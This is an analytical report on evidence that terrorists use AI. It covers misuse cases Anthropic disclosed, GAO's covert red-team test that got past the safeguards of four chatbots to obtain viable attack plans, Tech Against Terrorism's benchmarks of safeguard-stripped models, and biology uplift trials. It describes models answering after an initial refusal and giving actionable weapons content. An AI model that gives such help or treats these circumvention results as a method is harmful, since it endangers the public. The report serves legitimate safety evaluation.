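The closest case is in northern Yemen, where a cell used Claude in place of human software engineers while developing guided weapons. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working device. The Houthis, whom the United States put back on its list of foreign terrorist organisations in 2025, control much of northern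 Yemen, but Anthropic does not say in its account whom the cell worked for.

A failed test is weak evidence that AI is useless to such a group, because skilled engineers fail tests too. It does rule out the strongest claim, that Claude turned amateurs into weapon makers. According to Anthropic, the people in its weapons development cases already had expertise and access to hardware, and used the model for software. In the Yemeni case, AI may well have replaced staff the cell could not easily hire. That is serious help, and it would be almost necessary if the cell had no other way to get the software written. Anthropic says it had only a limited view of the overall programme, so it could not determine whether the help was necessary either.

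Anthropic also made cautious claims about biology. In one of its five cases, a researcher spent weeks discussing influenza experiments with older, weaker models, and the company estimated that the uplift was mainly clerical. It treats the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, but not that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) drew a similar lesson from another part of Anthropic's account, heading its section on hacking "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

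### Proving that AI made the difference

To show that AI was necessary, an investigator has to establish that the attacker asked the AI system about a step before carrying it out, that the answer was correct, that the attacker followed it, and that the attacker could not have got the same help elsewhere in time.

Chat records usually settle the first point. An expert can judge the second, but publishing the judgement would show other attackers which answers to trust. The third requires physical evidence, such as a device that reproduces unusual details of the advice, including its mistakes. Investigators can only estimate the fourth, because it is about something that did not happen. It would be persuasive if an attacker had tried for months with ordinary websites, failed, and then succeeded soon after turning to a chatbot, but no case described here followed that sequence.

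Police and prosecutors have little reason to go that far. A chat log in which a suspect asks how to hurt people is excellent evidence of intent, and a court can convict on it regardless of how good the answer was. Once prosecutors have proved intent, they don't need to establish how a search engine would have performed. Court files therefore contain plenty of evidence on the first of the four points but little on the last two.

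Investigators could improve this kind of evidence without publishing a method. When a case closes, they could state which of the four points they had established and how confident they were, while keeping the conversations under seal. A series of such statements would be more useful than a longer list of incidents.

### How many of the attacks were new

Nobody has identified a method in these cases that came from an AI system and was new to specialists.

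No one has shown, either, that an attack was of a type that similar actors had been unable to carry out before. The Yemeni cell might have been an example if its rocket had worked and if Claude's software had provided the capability it lacked. Boko Haram's use of AI is new to the group, but none of the published findings describes a type of attack that was new to comparable groups. The individual attackers mostly used, or planned to use, kinds of violence that others had carried out without AI.

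AI is much more likely to have brought novelty in scale, speed or cost. Propaganda has become cheaper to make, Boko Haram's former members describe faster and more accurate planning, and the Yemeni cell seems to have saved on engineers. All three qualify if a plausible account is enough, and many of the individual plots might too. Again, no case meets the stricter standard of comparing counts from before and after AI was used and excluding other causes. So far, Hall's word "incremental" fits the public cases better than his word "theoretical".

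### What the public cases leave out

The publicly known cases are a biased sample. Police learn most about AI use when they arrest someone and search their phone, so most of these cases involve foiled plots or clumsy attackers. Someone who types an attack plan into a commercial chatbot, using an account in their own name, is probably less careful than most attackers. If AI helps careful attackers more, the known cases understate how useful it is to terrorists.

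A successful attacker may leave no trace of having used AI, because the attacker is dead and the phone destroyed, or because the model ran on a private computer. Investigators might see only an unusually competent attacker and credit a training camp or a gifted bomb maker. This is a reason to keep an open mind about past attacks, but the lack of traces isn't evidence of hidden cases, since there would also be no traces if no such cases existed.

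The information officials release is incomplete and one-sided. Police in Montreal disclosed that AI was involved but withheld almost everything that would show how. A charge sheet gives the prosecution's account before the defence has answered it. MI5 says it has caught would-be attackers exploiting AI, but it has published no cases that a researcher could add to a database. Journalists are more likely to mention a chatbot than a library book, which raises the count of AI cases.

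AI companies' records also have gaps. Anthropic could see the Yemeni cell's work with Claude, but not what the cell did in the simulation software it had already built to run offline. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and describes them as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. A company may also see a warning sign and not report it. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* recounts a shooting whose perpetrator allegedly planned it with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the local police about the potential threat, but the company did not.

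## Tests of what AI models will tell a would-be attacker

Police files show what a suspect asked a chatbot, but seldom whether the answer was useful. Testers can check this directly by posing as attackers and having someone judge the answers. This is a form of red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries to see what they can get a system to do. It is much quicker than watching people try to build something, and the results make striking headlines.

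Two such tests attracted attention in the United States and Britain in 2026. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, spent hours at a time trying to extract attack plans from four chatbots, so its results are about what a persistent person can get out of a product. Tech Against Terrorism put single questions to many models and graded the answers to measure how readily models answer when nobody pushes them.

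### GAO's covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked GAO to look into the malicious use of commercial AI. According to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, with the testing in spring. GAO released its findings on November 18.

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests of the four most used platforms as of April 2026, which investigators identified from usage statistics as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After discussions with experts, the investigators chose two scenarios, an attack meant to kill many people and an attack on infrastructure meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots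 in test despite safeguards* (2026), they ran the experiment once with each platform and did not disclose which platform produced which result.

All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The investigators' prompts triggered safeguards each time, but the investigators always got past them. After working out with experts which parts of the plans they could safely validate, the investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable.

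The plans varied in quality. Two gave an exact date and time, while one named only a season. Mascaro reports that the investigators found roads in the wrong place in one case and a physical obstruction at the site in another. GAO still called the plans viable, which is reasonable because an attacker who visited the site would probably notice the same problems and might be able to work around them. But it also means that someone had to visit the site to find out what was wrong with the plan.

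### Old information, put together faster

GAO states on its summary page that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise take. Sceptics and alarmed officials can each quote part of that statement to support their view.

If the information was already available, the test does not support the idea that AI can invent attacks that are new to the world. GAO's claim is about speed, but nobody timed a similar investigator doing the same job with a search engine, so the "weeks or months" is an estimate, unlike the measured 12 hours. GAO also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

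The value of the time saved depends on how long the rest of the preparation takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 6 weeks to make a plan and 20 weeks to get ready to carry it out. An AI system that produces the plan in a day cuts the total from 26 weeks to about 20. That helps the attacker, but most of the work and most of the chances of getting caught remain.

Slow planning may also stop some attacks. Someone who starts planning in anger may calm down, confide in a friend or give up during six weeks of tedious reading. If a chatbot can supply a plan on the first day, more of these people might go on to the next stage, even if every fact in the plan was already public. The number of potential attackers who give up while planning is unknown, so the effect could be large or negligible.

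Putting information together is also a skill. Public advice on almost any practical subject includes material that is out of date, contradictory or wrong, and a beginner can't always tell which. For someone who wants to bake a wedding cake, a thousand recipes may be less useful than one good one. This weakens the objection that "it was all on the internet anyway", though less so if the chatbot confidently gives bad advice.

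### What four runs can show

In spring 2026, GAO investigators got detailed attack plans from each of the four most popular AI products. One success is enough to show that this was possible, so the safeguards on those products could not be relied on to stop a determined person.

The test provides much weaker evidence of how often this would work. Each run was a sustained effort over several hours, and GAO made only one per platform. If the investigators had only a one-in-two chance of success each time, they would still succeed all four times about 6 percent of the time. The results would therefore be unlikely if the safeguards usually held, but they can't show whether the safeguards fail every time or, say, 70 percent of the time. The results couldn't be used to rank the platforms either, even if GAO had named them. Random assignment prevented the investigators from pairing a platform with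 a scenario they expected to go well, but with one run each, nobody can separate the platform's behaviour from the difficulty of the scenario or from luck.

Without a comparison group, the test can't measure uplift. GAO could have asked a second team to write plans in the same 12 hours without AI, and had experts judge all the plans without knowing which team wrote them. If the second team had done nearly as well, the danger would come mostly from information that was already public. Some researchers have run similar controlled comparisons with other tasks.

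Nobody tried to carry out a plan, so "viable" is an expert opinion about a document. The test is good evidence that the platforms would provide such information and some evidence that the information was correct. It does not show whether an ordinary person could have acted on the information.

Hassan went further in a statement that Mascaro quotes, saying that the threat was no longer theoretical and that without action by Congress a major AI-assisted attack was only a matter of time. Real cases support her first point, since attackers already use chatbots, but a test of four products can't support the forecast. GAO concluded, more mildly, that the technology "can potentially be dangerous" and that its misuse is a growing risk. Showing that a risk is growing takes evidence from more than one date, and GAO tested each platform once. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security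 Committee from January 2027, plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks.

### How the companies replied

Anthropic conceded that people who try hard enough can extract harmful answers from AI models. It wrote that it took the finding seriously but could not verify GAO's results. ABC News reports that GAO redacted specific results from its published account and shared its findings with the companies on request. Anthropic's statement and the ABC News report can both be true, because a company might need the full conversations, rather than a description of them, to check the result against its own records.

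Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and Google said it was continuing to improve them. This is a fair point about nearly every test of this kind, because companies replace their models faster than auditors publish, but it doesn't show that the newer models would have refused. A newer model may have better safeguards, but it may also be more capable, which would make any answer that gets through more useful to an attacker. Google could find out whether its newer models refuse by inviting GAO to repeat the test.

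According to ABC News, all four companies told GAO they had taken steps to improve their models and safeguards since the spring. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings and to "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. None of the replies quoted in the press rejected the main finding, which is some reason to trust it, because the companies had an obvious motive to reject it if they could.

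### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of questions that testers put to many models to compare the results. Tech Against Terrorism published one on terrorism in July 2026, with prompts drawn from real terrorist use cases, and used it to test 27 models. Twenty-three were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and four were closed models, which customers can use only through a service. Two of the open-weight models were copies with their safeguards removed.

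*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses in total, or about 92 per model. The announcement mentions almost 2,500 prompts, which a reader could mistake for the number given to each model. The testers wrote each request in three versions, which differed in the purpose the user gave. If every model got the same set, each faced only about 31 different requests, spread over 26 kinds of misuse. The average over all the models is based on many responses, but a result for one model on one kind of misuse would be based on three or four.

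All the prompts were single questions. The testers did not follow up, argue with a refusal or try to get around it. To score an answer, they used software to run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could have found in a similar time. They then graded the difference between those findings and the model's answer. Hadley calls this difference uplift.

This improves on GAO's test because it accounts for what was already public. But the baseline is search results, not a person, so the score doesn't show what anyone could do with the answer. Hadley adds that a confident but nonsensical answer provides no uplift, but discusses accuracy as a further check for CBRN weapons and explosives (CBRNE). On other subjects, "usable" may mean only that an answer was specific and relevant.

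The models refused 57 percent of the requests outright. In another 15 percent, the model began by refusing but then gave the answer anyway, so a grader who read only the opening lines would have recorded a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism judged that around a third of all responses gave usable uplift. The remaining tenth or so apparently neither refused nor gave much help. A refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of danger, as the organisation itself warns.

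The CBRNE results are the most worrying. According to Hadley, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available online, and nine gave content that was technically accurate and detailed enough to act on. Even one such answer is too many on subjects like these. Because one answer is enough for a model to be counted, the totals would tend to rise if the testers asked more questions, and they give little indication of how often each model gave such answers.

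Models complied with between 17 and 42 percent of requests, depending on the purpose the user gave, even when the technical content was the same. Some difference is inevitable, because a scientist and an attacker can ask the same question and only the scientist should get an answer. But the overall average therefore depends on the mix of purposes the testers chose. Results also varied by subject, with models refusing about 80 percent of requests in one well-known category of weapon but only about a third in several others. Hadley's explanation is that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected.

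### The spread between models

Tech Against Terrorism ranked Claude and Falcon3, a model from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, as the safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The two copies without safeguards, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, ranked at the bottom along with two models from the French company Mistral. Whether a model was open or closed did not explain its rank. With about 92 answers per model, a score could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low by chance, so the order of models with similar scores means little, but chance can't explain the gap between the safest models and the copies without safeguards.

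An earlier test also found large differences. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes an investigation that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published with CNN in March 2026. The investigators posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and collected more than 700 responses from ten popular chatbots. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, including Perplexity in 100 percent and Meta AI in 97 percent, and that only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and that Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced new models.

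Claude did well in both of these tests, but GAO still extracted a plan from it and three other products. These results are consistent because GAO's investigators, unlike Tech Against Terrorism's testers, kept trying after a refusal. A high rank on a benchmark of single questions is good evidence about what an impulsive or lazy attacker would get, but weak evidence about what an attacker willing to spend a day trying would get.

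The three-in-five failure rate that made headlines in October comes from a larger run by Tech Against Terrorism, on more than 130 models. According to CBS News, a model failed if it scored under 90 out of 100 or gave even one "complete, specific answer" on a mass-casualty subject. A model that gives such an answer to one question in 100 would have a 63 percent chance of failing if testers asked it 100 questions of that kind. The rule is strict but defensible, since an attacker can also ask 100 questions. But the failure rate does not mean that three in five models usually help terrorists. Nor does comparing it with July's "around a third" show that things got worse, because the July figure is a share of answers, not of models.

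The October figure also depends on which models the testers included. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) notes that models modified to remove their safeguards failed every test, so a sample with more of them would have had a higher failure rate. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 before modification and about 3 afterwards. A good score for a company's original model therefore does not show that altered copies are safe. Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face replied that it regularly removes or restricts content that breaks its rules, and warned that some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations could undermine open research. Meta said its models undergo safety evaluations and its policies forbid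 harmful uses.

Sceptics point out that terrorists prefer cheap, simple technology. Hadley argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer fits that preference, and that no company can monitor it. This is a strong argument against relying on company safeguards and account bans. It is less convincing as evidence of what terrorists can achieve, because a score of 3 means that the model will answer almost anything, but the answers may be poor. Llama 3.1 8B is tiny by the standards of 2026, and Hadley acknowledges that removing safeguards can make a model perform worse.

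The Express Tribune also reports that the October study found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups had used the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. This finding presumably applies to the modified models, since the organisation's own tracker lists attackers who used ordinary commercial products.

### Errors in both directions

Tests of this kind can make AI look more dangerous than it is. A grader who isn't a specialist may reward an answer for being long, fluent and well organised even when a crucial step is wrong. GAO's site visits revealed problems that nobody would have found by reading the plan. A tester who already knows the subject may also improve the final plan, because an expert can spot a mistake and ask again, while a beginner might follow the bad advice.

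Testers also have less to fear than real attackers. A GAO investigator whose account is suspended can simply record the suspension, but an attacker has to worry that someone at the company has read the conversation and called the police, and may give up or make a mistake as a result. A test that looks only at the model's answers does not measure this part of a company's defences.

A journalist misleads readers by presenting results from tests with lowered safeguards as what any customer can get. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes between such results and what customers can get for some outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities.

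Tests can just as easily understate the risk. Attackers may be more patient than testers, know more about their subject, or have friends who can help them ask better questions. They can spend months on a project and return to the chatbot whenever something goes wrong, which neither a single question nor a 12-hour session captures. Hadley argues that many small pieces of help and encouragement can add up over a long exchange, and lists other things that the July benchmark left out, including images and models that carry out tasks by themselves. The benchmark was also only in English.

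For these reasons, Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor and says that the real-world risk is higher. Calling them a floor is fair if it means that a persistent user would get more answers than the testers did. But it doesn't follow that the risk is higher, because risk also depends on whether the answers are right, whether people can use them and how many people want to. The results could therefore overstate the risk even if models would answer more than the tests found.

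A company may have reduced the risk by fixing the weakness the week after the test, or increased it by releasing a new model with the same weakness and more knowledge. But makers of open-weight models cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so an old result for such a model stays valid for as long as anybody keeps the file.

### Five questions for the headline

The usual headline is some version of "AI gave us an attack plan". Before worrying about it, or dismissing it, a reader can ask:

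1. Which model was it, on what date, and with which safeguards? A current commercial product, a model that its maker has since replaced and a stripped copy call for different responses.
2. How hard did the testers have to try? An answer to the first question they typed is worse news about the safeguards than one they got after a day's work. It also matters how many attempts failed, which news stories often leave out.
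3. Who checked the plan, and how? A specialist who tested parts of it or visited the site is worth more than a journalist who found it convincing.
4. What could the same people have produced in the same time without AI? If nobody tried, the story contains no measurement of uplift, however alarming the plan was.
5. What would an attacker still have had to do? If the hard part comes after the planning, a good plan may bring an attack only slightly closer.

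## Studies of whether people do better with AI help

GAO's investigators got attack plans from four chatbots, but no second team tried the same task without a chatbot. An uplift trial compares how well people do with and without AI help. Since 2024, companies and research organisations have run several such trials on work related to weapons, mostly biological ones. Some detected no benefit, while in others people with AI did several times better. Much of the variation in results comes from differences in the tasks people were given.

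### How a trial works

Active Site, an American non-profit, ran a trial in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial was the largest public one of its kind at the time, and its design is a good example of the method.

Researchers can't test actual terrorists, so they recruit people who resemble the attacker in their threat model. Active Site recruited 153 adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects, so they knew more than the word "novice" suggests.

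A computer program randomly assigned 77 participants to work with AI and 76 to work without it. If people had chosen for themselves, the most able might have preferred AI, and their success would have made it look more useful than it was. With random assignment, the groups differ in such ways only by chance.

The trial measured what leading AI models added to the ordinary internet. The comparison group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, and could read discussion forums but not post in them. The organisers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters.

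Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Active Site chose five routine laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. It used a virus that is not known to cause disease. Participants were given goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

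The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each had come from. The team had also registered in advance that its main measure would be whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Researchers who choose the measure afterwards can look through dozens of results and report the most striking one. The participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, and their expectations may have affected how hard they tried.

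### Why a small trial can miss a doubling

Suppose that 5 in 100 people can complete a hard task without AI and 10 in 100 can complete it with AI. AI would then double the success rate, which would matter a great deal if the task were part of making a weapon. A researcher who puts 20 people in each group would expect, on average, one success without AI and two with it. Chance can easily hide a difference that small, and in almost four out of ten such trials the group with AI would do no better than the group without.

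In a trial with 100 people in each group, 5 might succeed without AI and 10 with it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if chance would produce it less than 5 percent of the time, so they would have to report "no significant difference". A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, this trial's power is about 25 percent, and raising it to 80 percent would require roughly 435 people in each group.

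"No significant difference" can therefore mean that AI does not help, or that the trial was too small to show whether it does. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, often shows which. If it runs from a small loss to a tripling, the trial has ruled out very little.

Researchers can get more statistical power from the same number of people by choosing an easier task or by scoring partial progress, although partial progress on a weapon may not matter much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)*, a report on a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, rejects the pursuit of statistical power and recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do. That is sensible for a developer who wants to know where users get stuck. But a description of a few people at work can't confirm or refute a claim that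 AI makes success twice as likely, because that claim is about frequencies.

### The first trials

The best-known early study is RAND's, from 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The result is also out of date, because the models were from the summer of 2023.

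In the same year, OpenAI published a study that also tested written work rather than laboratory work. AI CERTs, a training company, describes the result as a mild gain in accuracy with GPT-4.

Anthropic's trials in 2025 were the first of these studies to show a large effect. Novices worked for an extended period on written tasks about acquiring biological weapons, using Claude 3.7 and later the Claude 4 models. Gupta and colleagues give the uplift for Claude Opus 4 as 2.53 times, and the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model with extra protections. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that earlier uplift studies often had only 8 to 10 participants. At that size, one unusually able participant can shift a group's average considerably, so a ratio with two decimal places looks more precise than it is.

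### Written plans in 2026

Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, published a much larger planning trial in July 2026. It had 527 participants and covered all four CBRN domains, with about 45 people in most groups. For three of the domains, participants had to have taken at least one college course in a relevant subject without finishing a degree in it. Each participant played an extremist with a limited budget and wrote an attack plan, with or without an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

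One group used AI from the start, another never had it, and a third wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. The third group is a weak point in the design because nobody revised a plan without AI. People often improve a plan by looking at it again the next day, and researchers can't tell that effect apart from the model's help in this trial.

Amazon's team decided beforehand to call uplift "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological domain met that standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four domains. In chemistry, experts rated the AI-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction 69 percent of the time, but the trial did not confirm material uplift. A model can evidently give excellent answers without improving the final plan much,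 perhaps because people with a search engine find enough to write a similar one.

The experts also expected most of the plans to fail. By their lowest average ratings, AI-assisted plans had a 7 to 23 percent chance of leading to a weapon being delivered, depending on the domain. As in GAO's test, nobody carried out a plan. Amazon says it then changed the model's training and filters, repeated the test, and found the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

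In November 2026 Reflection, a company that makes open-weight models, reported a small planning trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)*. The comparison group used another open model, Kimi K3, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This design suits a company that wants to know whether releasing its model would add to what people can already download. It can't show how much either model helps compared with a search engine, because the difference between the two models could be zero even if both helped a great deal.

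### Biology on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of problems that people can solve at a computer. The problems ranged from multiple-choice questions to long programming tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for some of these tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Even the bottom of that range is a large effect, so the small number of participants can't alone explain the result.

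The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten participants without a science background did the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did the longer tasks, usually one each. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent with AI. Those rounded figures imply a slightly smaller ratio, and people with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

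Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Some participants must have asked poor questions or failed to recognise a good answer. If people learn to use the models better, the uplift on this kind of task could grow even if the models don't improve.

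### Work in a real laboratory

In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the comparison group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial is therefore evidence against a huge effect, but it does not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

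Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The tasks proved much harder, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some of the more detailed results suggested that AI helped. In the cell culture task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, just short of statistical significance, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

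The team also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is a fair summary of the data. AI probably helped somewhat, but it may not have helped at all.

Most experts had expected more participants to succeed. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12 percent would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent, while people with a record of accurate forecasting came closest, at 8 and 16 percent. The groups were small, but the result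 is a reason to be cautious when a specialist says from experience that a chatbot would let a beginner do the specialist's job, because the specialist may have forgotten how hard the work was at first.

### Why the trials disagree

The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)* compares Active Site's result with the fourfold gain on computer tasks, and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two studies used models from about the same period, so better models can't explain the gap. But their participants, tasks and scoring also differed, and any of these could account for part of it.

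A language model produces text, so in a trial that grades text it can do much of the work itself. A participant can copy a paragraph without understanding it and still get credit. In a laboratory, someone has to carry out the instructions by hand, notice when something looks wrong, and decide what to do next. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what the work should look like.

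Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than on paper. A plan with one serious error may still get nine marks out of ten from a grader, but carrying it out may produce nothing. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. The models also often made errors in the task that required analysing DNA sequences, which beginners would have struggled to catch.

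Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This adds to the doubts about praise from users such as the former Boko Haram fighter. People who want a tool but don't have it may be even less reliable judges of it.

AISI has published results that suggest AI helps more. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI checked the protocols' feasibility in a real laboratory, which is stronger evidence than a grader's opinion of the text. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI.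 This does not by itself show that they needed AI, because 5 people in Active Site's comparison group succeeded at the core tasks without it.

These findings are compatible if writing a workable protocol is only one of several obstacles. AI could make that obstacle much smaller while most beginners still fail at a later one. Researchers could test this most directly by having the same people write a protocol and then try to follow it. They could then see how often a highly rated protocol led to success, and use that to interpret the cheaper trials that stop at the writing.

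For now, a large effect in a written trial should worry people most when the end product is text or code, or when the attacker already has practical skills and lacks only the plan. It is weaker evidence about an untrained person who has to do physical work.

### Problems that better statistics won't fix

Models change faster than trials can report on them. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run uplift studies or were running them. One expert's team noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, although its name had stayed the same. A three-month trial may in effect test several products. One of the organisers of Active Site's trial counted four major model releases while it was running, in an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Companies had released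 more by the time the results appeared, six months after the last session. A weak result for the models of mid-2025 is therefore little reassurance about those of December 2026.

METR's account proposes running thorough trials about twice a year and using faster tests for the releases in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and the organiser considers skilled staff harder to find than money. The proposal works best for models that a company controls, because the company can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result, whereas people would already have downloaded an open-weight model by then.

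Participants also get better at using AI with practice. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete beginner to get little from AI at first, but perhaps to succeed after six months of practice. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models. A picture of a failed experiment might have been the most useful thing to upload. Results from such people may understate what a practised user could do. The comparison group is changing too, because ordinary search engines and office software now include AI. If researchers let the comparison group use last year's AI, the measured uplift may shrink even as people in both groups become more capable.

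Three of the 16 studies that the experts discussed were never likely to be published, for security or commercial reasons, so the public results may not be typical. People in the comparison group can also cheat by using AI, since anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas the comparison group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Four people in Active Site's comparison group admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

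A stand-in task may not resemble the real one closely enough. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which made success easier than it would be for someone working in secret. But it made success harder by banning study outside the sessions and contact with anyone who could help, and by ending the trial after eight weeks. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more. Researchers must also pick one route to a goal, so a trial that finds no uplift on that route can't rule it out on others.

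Ethics also limits what these studies can test. Gupta and colleagues write that researchers must not let anyone carry out attack plans outside a controlled setting. Experts will therefore still have to judge the last steps of an attack, however many people take part in trials. The results can also be an information hazard, so before publishing, Active Site had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weigh that risk.

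### Other weapons and other attackers

Most of the public trials relevant to terrorism concern biology, and few concern terrorism itself. Their participants are mainly students and other volunteers who don't want to hurt anyone, don't need to hide and have a safe place to work. Amazon's trial came closer to a real plot than most, because participants worked from an extremist's life story and terrorism specialists judged whether the police would stop the plot. But it still measured what cooperative people can write when they pretend to be attackers.

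Results from biology don't carry over to other weapons. In Amazon's trial, the same model, tested in the same way, produced material uplift in one domain but not in the other three. A biology result, whether weak or strong, is therefore no reason to believe or dismiss a warning about explosives or drones. None of the trials described here tested explosives or drones, so claims that AI helps terrorists with them have to rely on real cases and on tests of models' answers, neither of which measures uplift directly.

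Cyberattacks are easier to study, because volunteers can attempt realistic work on an isolated network without harming anyone. AISI commissioned RAND to run such a trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial looked at attackers below expert level, who had received less attention than skilled ones, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. A practice network may still be simpler than a real company's, and real defenders respond to attacks. An expert working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the uplift a study measures doesn't matter if the study isn't realistic.

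In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) proposes that testers state in advance which attacker they have in mind. His list covers technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. In those terms, most of the trials described here cover one kind of attacker, an individual with little training who works alone for between a few hours and two months. METR notes that teams of experts are much harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define when the work is new. The trials therefore provide little evidence about a group like Boko Haram, whose specialised units can share what they learn and keep trying for years.

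## From evidence to a risk estimate and a decision

A trial can show how often beginners finish a laboratory task with and without AI. Someone who has to decide whether to release or restrict a model also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would try, and how much damage they would do. Risk analysts multiply these factors together:

*expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success*

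The result is an average over many imagined years, so it doesn't predict what will happen in any particular one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten groups each attempt a certain kind of attack once every two years, or 0.5 times a year. Two percent of attempts succeed, and each successful attack kills 50 people. The expected harm is 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 50, or 5 deaths a year. That average reflects about one successful attack every ten years, with no deaths in most years.

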